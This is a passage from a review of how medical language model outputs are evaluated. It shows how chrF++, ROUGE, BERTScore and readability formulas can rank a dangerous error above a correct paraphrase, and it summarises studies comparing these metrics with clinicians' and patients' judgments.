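Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, chose these settings by comparing scores with people's ratings of individual translated sentences. With characters alone, the average correlation was 0.562 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.574 for 2 and 3. She preferred 2 because too much weight on recall can cause problems when developers tune a system to raise its score. Another team had found that $\beta = 3$ led to overly long sentences.

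She added the words because character matching seemed to score translations slightly too high, while a metric based on sequences of up to four words gave many good translations low scores. The word metric's average correlation with the ratings was 0.526, and dropping the sequences of three and four words raised it to 0.552. Combining characters with single words and word pairs raised it to 0.585. The gain over characters alone is small, and the ratings covered only translations into English and Russian.

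Medical papers often report three other metrics. BLEU measures the precision of word sequences, usually of one to four words, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE is a family of metrics that count shared words (ROUGE-1), shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts (ROUGE-L). BERTScore, as Zhi and colleagues describe it, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then compares the numbers. A synonym can therefore raise the BERTScore, but it can raise the chrF++ score only if it shares letters with the original word.

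### A dangerous error that scores 63 and a correct sentence that scores 9

Suppose the reference is "Patient denies chest pain." One model writes "Patient reports chest pain.", which means the opposite. Another writes "No thoracic discomfort.", which is stiff but means nearly the same. The table shows the counts for both. The counts are case-sensitive and include the full stop as both a character and a word, as in Popovic's script *chrF_pp.py* (2017).

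| Sequences | In the reference | In "reports" | Shared | In "No thoracic…" | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 23 | 24 | 19 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 characters | 22 | 23 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 characters | 21 | 22 | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| 4 characters | 20 | 21 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 characters | 19 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 characters | 18 | 19 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 word | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 words | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

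For the sentence with "reports", average precision is 0.615 and average recall is 0.636:

$$\frac{5 \times 0.615 \times 0.636}{4 \times 0.615 + 0.636} = 0.632$$

For the correct paraphrase, precision is 0.097, recall is 0.085 and the score is 0.087. On a scale from 0 to 100, the paraphrase gets 8.7 and the dangerous error gets 63.2. The paper averages precision and recall across the eight lengths before combining them, while the script calculates a score for each length and then averages the scores. For these two sentences, the results agree to one decimal place.

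ROUGE-1 has the same problem. If we ignore the full stop, "Patient reports chest pain." shares three of its four words with the reference, while the paraphrase shares none.

The next table applies the formula to other changes.

| Reference | Model's note | What changed | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give morphine 5 mg. | Give morphine 50 mg. | Ten times the dose | 78.3 |
| Tender left calf. | Tender right calf. | Wrong leg | 52.9 |
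| Tender left calf. | Left calf tender. | Word order only | 47.0 |
| Patient denies chest pain. Tender left calf. | Tender left calf. Patient denies chest pain. | Order of the sentences only | 93.0 |
| Patient denies chest pain. | Patient denies chest pain. Tender left calf. | One sentence added | 86.6 |
| Patient denies chest pain. Tender left calf. | Patient denies chest pain. | One sentence missing | 61.8 |

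The sentence naming the wrong leg scores higher than the one naming the correct leg in a different word order. Of all the single-sentence changes, the overdose scores highest because it adds only one character. In a full note of 200 words, an error like this would hardly affect the score.

Swapping whole sentences lowers the chrF++ score only slightly, because it changes only the sequences that span two sentences. That is reasonable if two symptoms appear in a different order. But in a SOAP note, a model could also put a patient's own guess about the diagnosis under Assessment instead of Subjective and lose very few points.

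The last two rows show the effect of $\beta = 2$. Adding the sentence about the calf lowers the score by 13 points, and leaving it out lowers it by 38. The 13-point drop doesn't depend on whether the added sentence is true. An invented sentence with the same number of characters and words would lower the score by the same amount, because the note already matches everything in the reference and the addition lowers precision only through its length.

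### One reference note

These weaknesses matter less in translation, where the original sentence determines the content. A doctor writing a note also decides what to include, how much detail to give and how much to abbreviate. Two good notes on the same consultation can therefore share much less wording than two good translations. If the benchmark has only one reference note, a model loses points for every difference from that doctor's choices.

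The reference note can also be wrong. PriMock57 is a set of 57 mock primary care consultations that clinicians acted out from case cards, and the doctor in each consultation also wrote the note. One doctor wrote that the patient's wife and children were all vomiting. A clinician who checked the recording found that the patient had mentioned vomiting in only one child. A model that recorded this correctly would lose points for differing from the reference.

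How a reference note was written can also favour some models. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) used reference notes from real consultations. A summarisation model had written the first drafts of these notes, and the researchers suspect that this raised the word overlap with the notes they were scoring. A model with a similar style would score higher without being more accurate.

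Popović's script accepts several references and uses the one that gives the highest score, which would help if benchmarks had more than one note per case. Another option is to publish separate results for different kinds of reference, as *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) does for 28 systems that answer patients' questions about a hospital stay. One reference is a clinician's answer, and the other combines the patient's question with the essential sentences from the hospital notes. If a system did well against only one of them, its style might be the reason.

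Chinese creates a different problem because it has no spaces between words. Popović's script counts the sentence 患者否认胸痛。 ("The patient denies chest pain.") as a single word. That word matches only if the other sentence is identical, and the sentence contains no word pairs. The script still divides the total by eight, the number of n-gram orders, so even a perfect copy of this sentence scores only 87.5.

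The dangerous error in Chinese is 患者主诉胸痛。 ("The patient complains of chest pain."). Its score depends on how the evaluator handles the words:

- 17.7 if the script receives the sentences as they are
- 31.2 if another program first inserts spaces between the words
- 23.6 with characters only

Popović used only the character version for Chinese in a 2017 comparison of translation metrics, because it is generally unclear what counts as a Chinese word. A study that reports chrF++ for Chinese notes needs to explain how it split them into words. All three scores are far below the 63.2 for the English sentence, although the medical error is the same, so chrF++ scores in different languages aren't comparable.

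### What happens when clinicians count the errors

The invented examples show that chrF++ can rank an error above a correct sentence, but not how often this happens with real notes. An overlap metric could still be useful if models that make more errors also tend to write notes that look less like the reference.

Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, tested this with PriMock57. They fine-tuned ten versions of BART, an older language model, to write the Subjective part of a note. Five general practitioners listened to all 57 consultations. For each consultation, they corrected four notes by the models and one by the consulting doctor, without knowing that a human had written one of them. They also listed every incorrect statement and omission, and the software timed their corrections.

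The models' notes had an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the doctors' notes. The five doctors who evaluated the notes agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum acceptable level, they reached 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.374 for omissions, partly because some doctors write down far more than others. The researchers averaged the evaluators' judgments to reduce this noise.

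They then compared 18 automatic metrics with the doctors' judgments. One was the original chrF, which compares sequences of characters but not words. Another was *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other. Turning "denies" into "reports" takes five edits, and turning 5 mg into 50 mg takes one.

The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. Positive values mean notes closer to the reference had fewer errors or took less time to correct. The first column uses each metric's average score over three references: the consulting doctor's note, the evaluator's own rough notes and the corrected version of the model's note. The other columns use one reference each.

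| Metric | Number of errors | Correction time: doctor's note | Correction time: evaluator's notes | Correction time: corrected note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.581 | 0.341 | −0.075 | 0.460 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.285 | 0.646 |
| BLEU | 0.698 | 0.382 | 0.098 | 0.642 |
| BERTScore | 0.710 | 0.497 | 0.340 | 0.688 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.650 | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.780 |

Edit distance predicted correction time at least as well as BERTScore, although it is the simplest metric in the table. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that this is because both edit distance and correction time measure the work of changing one text into another. The 0.780 in the last column needs particular caution because the doctors produced the corrected note by editing the model's note, so the distance between the two is close to a direct count of their edits.

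chrF did worst of the five in every column. With the doctor's note as the reference, which is the usual arrangement in a benchmark, its correlation with correction time was 0.341. The number of sentences in the note had a correlation of 0.413. Counting sentences would therefore have predicted the doctors' work better than chrF did. The comparison may even flatter the metrics, because the doctor's note was both the reference and one of the five notes, and it would match itself perfectly.

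The results for errors are better. Averaged over the references, chrF scores had a correlation of 0.504 with incorrect statements and 0.483 with omissions. Note length correlated about as strongly with incorrect statements (0.52), since longer notes have more room for them, but much less with omissions (0.183). So chrF provided some information about omissions that length didn't. The study didn't test chrF++, but its extra word matches might have helped, since BLEU and most versions of ROUGE did better than chrF.

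Ben Abacha and colleagues ran a larger study of 21 metrics on seven datasets, but did not include chrF. For three of the datasets, annotators with medical training compared the facts in the models' summaries with those in the references and counted omissions and hallucinations. The table shows how ROUGE-1 recall and ROUGE-1 precision correlated with the two error rates in those three datasets. A negative correlation is good, because it means that higher scores go with fewer errors.

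| Data | Recall: omissions | Recall: hallucinations | Precision: omissions | Precision: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 short dialogue summaries | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| 182 radiology summaries | −0.74 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| 54 full consultation notes | −0.84 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.73 |

Recall was much better at detecting omissions, and precision was better at detecting hallucinations. ROUGE-1 recall was useless for detecting hallucinations in the short summaries. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, chrF correlated almost equally with omissions and hallucinations. This doesn't support what I would expect of chrF++, which is that it detects omissions better because it gives more weight to recall.

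The results also varied greatly with the data. In four further sets of 540 to 3,397 note sections each, the correlation between ROUGE-1 recall and omissions was only −0.15 to −0.21. The annotators of these sets marked phrases instead of facts, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, a correlation of −0.84 on 54 notes is a weak basis for trusting the metric on another dataset.

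### Newer evidence

The models in both studies are much weaker than current ones, and their notes contained contradictions, repetitions and nonsense. Newer models may make fewer and subtler errors. Overlap would then probably be a worse guide, because more of the differences from the reference would be harmless variations in wording. None of the newer studies tests this directly with consultation notes.

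In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on about 5,000 conversations that ChatGPT had generated. They then compared the fine-tuned model's replies to patients with the original model's. The paper appeared in March 2026 but is dated April 2024. On 84 exchanges, fine-tuning raised all five overlap scores, with BLEU rising from 0.003 to 0.022 and ROUGE-1 from 0.182 to 0.221. But when GPT-4 graded replies to 20 questions from 1 to 5, it gave the original model slightly higher marks on all four criteria, such as 2.80 against 2.65 for accuracy.

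The data are too weak to support Sun and colleagues' description of this as a profound disagreement. None of the differences in GPT-4's marks was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.40 and 0.76, and twenty replies are too few to show whether fine-tuning helped, harmed or made no difference. The reference replies came from the same collection as the training data, so overlap probably rose because the model learned their style. No clinician rated the replies, so we can't tell which of the two scores better reflected their quality.

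*Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, from March 2026, is more favourable to overlap metrics. It compared BLEU and ROUGE-L scores for dental scan reports with experts' ratings. The scores correlated at −0.53 to −0.56 with clinicians' preference rankings and at −0.45 to −0.48 with ratings of medical safety. The correlations are negative presumably because experts gave better reports lower numbers. The study concludes that the metrics are useful for quick comparisons but that experts are still needed to assess safety and correctness. Scan reports follow a more fixed pattern than consultation notes, which probably helps any overlap metric.

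BERTScore, which compares meaning, doesn't solve the problem either. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) compared BERTScore and an LLM judge with human marks for short medical answers in Arabic. Across models, BERTScore's correlation with the human marks was 0.802 and the judge's was 0.978. These correlations measure how well each method ranks models, not how well it identifies wrong answers.

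Even a high correlation for individual texts can be misleading. Researchers often validate new metrics for radiology reports by correlating their scores with radiologists' annotations in one dataset, where the radiologists compared a real report with one that a metric such as BERTScore had retrieved. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with these annotations isn't enough to show that a metric is reliable in practice. A benchmark could test reliability more directly by changing "left" to "right" or 5 mg to 50 mg in good notes and measuring how far the score falls.

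### The case for using it anyway

chrF++ runs on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second per note, and it gives the same result every time. An LLM judge costs more, may score the same note differently on a second attempt, and may no longer be available when another group wants to repeat the study. chrF++ also needs no list of medical terms and no special preparation of the text.

Researchers need to use the same settings to get repeatable scores. The version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, leaves words out of the calculation by default, so a researcher who doesn't change this setting gets chrF instead of chrF++. This lowers the score for the English example only slightly, from 63.2 to 62.6, but the word setting matters much more in Chinese.

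The main argument for chrF++ in medicine is that it tolerates small differences in spelling. *Towards Scalable SOAP Note Generation* (2025) considers it particularly suitable for clinical text because small variations such as plurals and typing errors are common there, and gives the example of "carcinoma" and "carcinomas". *Skin-SOAP* (2025) makes the same argument in the same words. The calculation supports it, since exact word matching scores the pair 0, while the character part of chrF++ scores it 96.8.

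But small differences in spelling can matter in medicine. A patient with "carcinomas" rather than a "carcinoma" has more than one tumour. "Hyperglycaemia" is high blood sugar and "hypoglycaemia" is low, yet the character part of chrF++ gives this pair a score of 67.7. Tolerating small differences helps when the variation is a typing error or a British spelling, but chrF++ cannot distinguish those cases from a change of meaning.

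chrF++ is most useful for comparing versions of one system on the same cases, with the same references. If a new version's score drops by 10 points, something has probably gone wrong, and someone should read the notes. A rise of one or two points is much harder to interpret. Researchers can also report overlap alongside a check of the content, as Kalavantavanich and colleagues did in October 2026 with ROUGE-L and fact checks.

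### When two kinds of score agree

*When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) used both kinds of score to study whether *reasoning mode*, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, improves clinical notes. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B wrote SOAP notes from 326 transcripts, each with reasoning mode on and off. Of these, 250 came from the synthetic dataset OMI Health, 66 from ACI-Bench, a set of role-played medical visits with notes, and only 10 from PriMock57.

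Seven automatic metrics, including chrF++, compared each note with the reference. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, also scored the notes from 1 to 5. The table shows the average results with reasoning mode off and on, weighting the three datasets equally.

| Model | chrF++: off | On | GPT-5.4 mini's mark: off | On | Gemma's mark: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.456 | 0.353 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 4.70 | 3.62 |
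| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.430 | 0.421 | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.417 | 0.413 | 3.95 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 4.50 |

All three scores fell sharply for GPT-5.4 and changed little for the other models. The agreement between chrF++ and the judges is weaker support for the result than it appears, because the two kinds of score aren't independent. The prompt gave the judges the reference note along with the transcript and the model's note. If a note left out something in the reference or added something that wasn't there, that difference would lower its chrF++ score, and a judge could mark it down for the same difference. Faisal acknowledges that the judges may partly have rewarded similarity to the reference.

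Another part of the experiment suggests that the judges did more than measure similarity to the reference notes. Faisal had the models write notes after seeing one example from the same dataset, which showed the style of the reference notes. With reasoning mode off, the example raised chrF++ for all three models, by 0.016 to 0.028. The marks GPT-5.4 mini gave fell very slightly for all three, while Gemma's rose for two and fell for one. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they don't simply follow the overlap scores.

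The size of GPT-5.4's fall in reasoning mode depends heavily on the ten PriMock57 cases, which make up a third of the average. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, GPT-5.4's mark fell by 1.6 points on those ten notes and by only 0.31 on the 250 from OMI Health. If every transcript counts equally, the overall fall is about 0.40 points instead of 0.82 with that judge, and about 0.49 instead of 1.08 with Gemma. Reasoning mode lowered GPT-5.4's marks on all three datasets, so its average falls however they are weighted.

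GPT-5.4's chrF++ scores were also unusually uncertain with reasoning mode on. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.297 to 0.408, compared with 0.445 to 0.468 with the mode off. One possible explanation is that most of the notes were about as good as before and a minority were very bad, for example because they were empty or cut off. Faisal doesn't report how many notes failed in this way. Failures this obvious would lower both kinds of score, so agreement between the scores would be little evidence that they also agree on complete notes with a wrong dose or a missing symptom. It would help to count the failed notes and have the judges mark the rest again without the reference.

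## Measuring readability

In studies of medical language models, "readability" can mean either a formula based on sentence and word length or a rubric for how well a clinical note is organised and how easily a clinician can use it. A note can score well on one and badly on the other.

### The formulas and a tenfold overdose

Rudolf Flesch published the best-known formula, Flesch Reading Ease, in 1948:

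$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. *Large Language Models in Shoulder Dislocation* (Ayas, Sözlü and colleagues, 2026) describes text scoring 90 to 100 as very easy, 60 to 70 as standard and below 30 as very difficult.

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level turns the same two averages into a US school grade, so lower scores mean easier text:

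$$\text{Grade Level} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A third formula, SMOG, estimates the grade from the number of words with three or more syllables in a sample of sentences.

Suppose Ruth Adler gets this instruction for her blood thinner some months after her pulmonary embolism: "Take one 10 mg tablet each morning. Call us if you notice any bleeding." The instruction has two sentences, 14 words and 19 syllables, if "10" and "mg" count as one each.

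$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 7 - 84.6 \times \frac{19}{14} = 84.9$$

$$0.39 \times 7 + 11.8 \times \frac{19}{14} - 15.59 = 3.2$$

By these scores, a third grader could read it. If the model mistakenly wrote "100 mg" instead of "10 mg", the scores would still be 84.9 and 3.2, even though that much of a blood thinner could cause dangerous bleeding. Ayas and colleagues' calculator, for example, counts groups of vowels and gives every word at least one syllable, so it counts "10" and "100" as one syllable each. If the numbers were spelled out, Reading Ease would fall to 80.8, but only because "one hundred" is longer than "ten".

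The two Flesch formulas can rank texts differently because Reading Ease gives word length more weight, relative to sentence length, than Grade Level does. Adding one syllable per ten words affects the Reading Ease score as much as adding about eight words to each sentence, but affects the Grade Level score only as much as adding three. Reading Ease therefore penalizes medical writing relatively more, because many medical words are long.

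### Abbreviations, drug names and bullet points

The next table gives the scores for three ways of telling Adler what happened to her, with syllables counted by vowel groups.

| Sentence | Reading Ease | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|
| You had a PE. | 118.2 | −2.2 |
| You had a blood clot in your lung. | 114.1 | −0.7 |
| You had a pulmonary embolism. | 32.6 | 10.0 |

The abbreviation gets the easiest score, although it is probably the version Adler is least likely to understand. A model could therefore improve its score by abbreviating everything. A text made up of one-syllable sentences gets the easiest possible scores, about 121 for Reading Ease and −3.4 for Grade Level. Neither formula has a limit for difficult text.

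Drug names have the opposite effect. If Adler's instruction reads "one 10 mg rivaroxaban tablet" instead of "one 10 mg tablet", Reading Ease falls from 84.9 to 63.9 and the grade rises from 3.2 to 6.2. But the longer version is safer for someone who takes several medicines, because it identifies which tablet to take. She can also match the name to the one printed on the box without knowing how to pronounce it.

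Bulleted lists are hard to score because their items often have no full stop. Ayas and colleagues' calculator replaces bullet symbols and line breaks with spaces, so a list of eight five-word items without full stops becomes one 40-word sentence. Compared with counting each item as a sentence, this lowers Reading Ease by about 36 points and adds almost 14 school grades, although most people would find the list easier to read than the same words in a paragraph. Studies that use different software can therefore get very different scores for the same text, especially for chatbot answers with many lists.

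Clinical notes are full of all three. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) created artificial hospital notes for NHS England. After feedback from clinicians, they added an option to give each simulated staff member a writing style, to make the notes more realistic. One style consists of bullet points. Another uses very short notes with abbreviations and shortened words that only other medical staff need to understand.

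A note like that can be good for a colleague who needs the facts quickly and knows the abbreviations. Advice for patients needs a different target, and many studies aim for a sixth-grade reading level. Applying this target to SOAP notes would penalise a model for using the correct medical terms.

### The READ rubric

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring notes with a rubric called READ. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each note a score from 1 to 5 on five items. The table summarises the lowest and highest scores.

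| Item | A note gets 1 if | A note gets 5 if |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Core parts such as the history or examination are missing and the order is chaotic | Every part is there, in the standard order |
| Logical order | The course of the illness can't be reconstructed | It runs from onset to outcome, with precise times and clear causes |
| Terminology | Misused terms or made-up abbreviations make it impossible to interpret | The terms are precise and the abbreviations clearly defined |
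| Redundancy | Irrelevant material hides the main content | It is highly condensed and repeats nothing |
| Prominence of key findings | Key findings are buried among minor ones | Critical findings stand out at once |

The last item in the published rubric is named "information sufficiency", but its criteria cover how easy the key findings are to spot. The redundancy scale has a gap. A note gets 2 if more than 20% of it is non-essential and 3 if less than 10% is irrelevant, so a note with 15% unnecessary content fits neither description.

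Adler's original SOAP note would probably score well on redundancy because it is short. It would lose points on structure because it omits her medicines and allergies, which the doctor model never asked about. READ therefore depends partly on the interview, although its name suggests a measure of presentation. As with the SOAP rubric, the invented line about her family would not lower the score and might raise it, since a missing family history can lower the mark for structure.

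On the larger of Chen and colleagues' two datasets, average READ scores ranged from 64.0 for Baichuan-M2-32B to 78.8 for MDAgents, a system of cooperating models that runs on DeepSeek-V3.2. Averages on the SOAP rubric ranged more widely, from 25.6 to 63.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that READ scores varied less because the fluency of modern models has largely reached its limit. This explanation isn't convincing, because READ has no item for fluency and even the best average is well below full marks.

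The scale may be responsible. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they convert five marks into a score out of 100. If they multiply the total by four, a note with a 3 on every item scores 60 and a note with a 4 on every item scores 80. All the published averages for both datasets lie between 60 and 80. A judge that gives mostly 3s and 4s would produce this pattern, whatever the real differences between the models. This judge also agreed with physicians less on READ than on any other rubric.

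A note can easily score high on READ and low on Flesch. For example, an emergency doctor can understand the note "Acute pulmonary embolism. Intravenous heparin started" at a glance, and its wording is precise and condensed, as READ requires. But its six words have 18 syllables, so its Reading Ease is −50 and its Grade Level is 21, well beyond a university degree.

Chen and colleagues score plain language in the conversation with the patient, where one item of their rubric gives 5 points for clear explanations without complicated medical terms. GPT-4o had the highest average on this item, 4.91, but its READ average of 67.7 was lower than most. Qwen3-Max had the highest READ average of the single models, 75.0, and scored 4.38 for plain language. Across the 14 single models on this dataset, the two averages correlate at about −0.57. Fourteen models and one judge are too few to establish a general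 rule, but the result suggests that a benchmark shouldn't use READ to predict how clearly a model talks to patients.

### How well the formulas match readers' judgments

In *MedReadMe*, Jiang and Xu (2024) tested the formulas against human ratings of 4,520 sentences from medical texts, including Wikipedia articles, research papers and their plain-language summaries. University students without medical training rated each sentence on a six-level difficulty scale. To check the students' work, the researchers also showed them ordinary sentences with known ratings.

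The table shows how each measure correlated with the ratings, averaged over seven groups of sources, and the range between the groups.

| Measure | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the sentence | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.74 |
| SMOG | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| Flesch-Kincaid plus number of jargon terms | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.84 |
| SMOG plus number of jargon terms | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.81 |

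On average, Flesch-Kincaid was hardly better than counting words. It did worst on texts from the journal eLife, where its correlation was 0.20. Adding the number of jargon terms raised this to 0.64 and improved the results for every other group except Cochrane reviews, where Flesch-Kincaid already worked well.

Jargon matters partly because some terms are hard even when their words are short or common. Jiang and Xu separate terms that a reader can understand after a quick Google search, such as the name of a drug, from terms that need extensive research. They put "anti-tumour necrosis factor failure" in the difficult group, though "factor" and "failure" are common words. A formula that counts syllables doesn't account for the special meaning these words have together.

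Jiang and Xu did not test Flesch Reading Ease, but it uses the same two averages as Flesch-Kincaid, so it probably has similar weaknesses. The formulas may work better on whole leaflets than on single sentences, since a longer text gives more stable averages.

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, April 2026) compared the formulas with patients' opinions of whole answers. Its 50 questions and expert answers came from MedQuAD, a collection drawn from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health. Several models answered the same questions or rewrote the experts' answers. Without knowing the source of the answers, patients rated from 1 to 5 how easy they were to understand.

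| Answer | Grade Level | Patients' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral, formal prompt | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5, formal prompt | 16.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5, plain-language prompt | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Expert's answer, rewritten by GPT-5 | 10.3 | 4.4 |

By the formula, GPT-5's formal answers were more than five grades harder than the experts', yet patients found them easier. The last two rows have almost the same grade, but their ratings differ by 0.9 points. Something other than word and sentence length must have influenced the patients, perhaps the order of the explanation or how directly it answered the question.

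The formal prompt instructed every model to use a scientific tone and continuous prose without bullet points, so GPT-5's high grade doesn't show that it naturally writes for academics. The plain-language prompt, which Barone and colleagues call an "empathy" prompt, hardly mentions feelings. Its instructions are to use short sentences and common words and to lower the Flesch-Kincaid scores. The fall in GPT-5's grade from 16.9 to 10.0 mainly shows that it can follow these instructions.

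The results also depend on the texts. Barone and colleagues repeated the study with 50 questions from an online medical service. In this repeat, patients rated the physicians' own answers 4.7 for ease of understanding, although the answers' average grade of 12.5 was slightly higher than the MedQuAD answers' grade. GPT-5's formal answers were rated 4.8 despite a grade of 17.6. Ratings this close to the maximum left little room to measure an improvement.

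### Does easier text cost accuracy?

A model that simplifies its answer might drop an important condition or replace a precise statement with a wrong one. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in answers to 400 eye questions they had collected from YouTube comments. Each question fell into one of three levels of Reading Ease, and the models had to answer at the same level.

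The first method gave the model the Flesch formula and had it estimate the question's reading level. In the second, a short script calculated the level and gave the model instructions on how to write. The third asked the model to judge the level from the wording, without a formula, and barely matched the level of the answers to that of the questions. The table shows the share of answers that LLM judges rated accurate.

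| Model | No readability control | Model uses the formula | Script sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Gemini 3 | 98.75% | 98.5% | 98.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 97% | 95.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 90% | 83.75% | 85.5% |

Controlling readability made almost no difference to the accuracy of the three larger models. The accuracy of the small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20b, fell by 6.25 percentage points when it had to use the formula, the only statistically significant drop within any model. Its accuracy was also lower when it aimed for the easiest level, which suggests it struggled to write simply and get the medicine right at the same time.

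The script worked best for every model. GPT 5.2's estimates of Reading Ease were off by an average of almost 24 points, and Gemini 3's by about 8. A few lines of code can calculate the score reliably at almost no cost, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

The accuracy measure was lenient, however, because an answer counted as accurate if it contained nothing clinically wrong, even if it left out details from the ophthalmologist's reference answer. A separate completeness score, from 1 to 3, measured only whether the answer addressed the user's explicit questions. If someone asked whether floaters in the eye are normal and a simplified answer left out the warning signs of a detached retina, neither score would necessarily fall. Completeness dropped slightly for all four models when the script set the level, for example from 2.91 to 2.80 for GPT 5.2.

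Matching an answer's readability to the question's can also fail when the question lacks punctuation. Many people type online comments without full stops. Suppose a patient writes 120 simple words with no punctuation, averaging 1.3 syllables each. A formula that relies on punctuation treats them as one sentence and gives a Reading Ease score of −25. The system would then answer in its most complex style. Bulla and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is less stable for short or ungrammatical text, and they set the scores of 26 of their 400 questions to zero because they were negative.

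Patients and experts may also prefer different versions of an answer. When GPT-5 rewrote the physicians' answers from the online service, the patients' rating for ease of understanding rose from 4.7 to nearly 5, but the experts' average for accuracy fell from 5 to 3. The accuracy ratings had a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what two experts would produce if one gave a 1 and the other a 5. Barone and colleagues' data are therefore not enough to establish whether the rewriting introduced errors. A few more experts, or a fact check against the original answers, would help.

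Ayas and colleagues tested whether answers that are easier to read also tend to be better. In May 2026 they put 65 questions about a dislocated shoulder to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, and surgeons and physiotherapists scored the 195 answers. The correlation between Reading Ease and accuracy was 0.06 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Gemini and −0.06 for DeepSeek, none statistically significant.

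Most answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, so the study would have had difficulty finding a strong relationship between accuracy and readability. Ayas and colleagues therefore also looked for potentially dangerous content. They found clinically important errors or omissions in ten answers, seven of them from DeepSeek. Six of those seven were about rehabilitation, where DeepSeek's accuracy scores didn't differ significantly from the other models'. DeepSeek's answers were also the hardest to read on average, but with only three models, it could easily be a coincidence that the same model had the most errors and the least readable answers.

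One of the ten answers, from Gemini, gave a detailed painkiller schedule, including high doses of ibuprofen, without properly addressing who shouldn't take them. A schedule like this can be very easy to read, which would make it easier for a patient with kidney disease to follow, even though such patients should usually avoid ibuprofen.

### Whether patients understand the advice

Readability still matters because patients can't follow advice they don't understand. If Adler reads that she should report "melaena" but doesn't know it means black, tarry stools, she may not call when her blood thinner causes bleeding in the stomach. The instruction would still get full marks for accuracy. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, note that complex medical terms make information harder to understand and can affect treatment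 decisions and whether patients take their medicines as prescribed.

Putting medical documents into plain language is one of the more common uses of language models in medical communication. Of the 96 studies in Chang and colleagues' review, 23 used models for this purpose. Thirteen of these dealt with radiology reports, five with pathology reports and five with hospital discharge summaries.

A better readability score doesn't guarantee better understanding, because even when the words are plain, a reader may miss the main point or not know how it applies to them. According to Bulla and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether readability changes alone improve comprehension. They cite a 1998 study of a leaflet about polio vaccination, in which simpler language and a more appealing design did not raise comprehension to an acceptable level. Barone and colleagues, however, cite a study in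 which GPT-5 improved people's comprehension of medical information.

Patients' ratings aren't enough either, because people can find a text easy and still misunderstand it. A direct test would give Adler her instructions and then ask how many tablets she should take, when she should take them, and what should make her call. Researchers could give the original text to one group and the simplified version to another, then compare their answers. They should also check both versions for errors, because a patient can read "100 mg" and repeat it correctly even if the dose is wrong.

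A simulated patient is a poor substitute for a real reader in this test. The language model that plays Adler can define melaena, even if its prompt says that it has no medical knowledge. It could be prompted to act confused, but then the result would depend on which words its designers expected patients to find difficult. Consultation benchmarks can measure how plainly a doctor model writes, but researchers need real readers to find out whether people understand the advice.

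## Putting several metrics into one benchmark

A benchmark that reports several scores can rank the same models in different orders. The evaluation that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026 is a clear example. It reports every system's average scores for notes, readability, text overlap, consultation skills and diagnostic accuracy.

### Nineteen systems and two sets of cases

The evaluation's main purpose was to test Aegle, which imitates a meeting of hospital specialists. After each of the patient's answers, a coordinating model decides whether to consult other language models acting as specialists, such as a urologist or an oncologist. The specialists suggest questions and additions to the note without seeing each other's suggestions. Another model merges the suggestions and talks to the patient. Once the history is complete, Aegle freezes the facts. The specialists propose diagnoses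 only after this step, to keep the system from settling on one too early.

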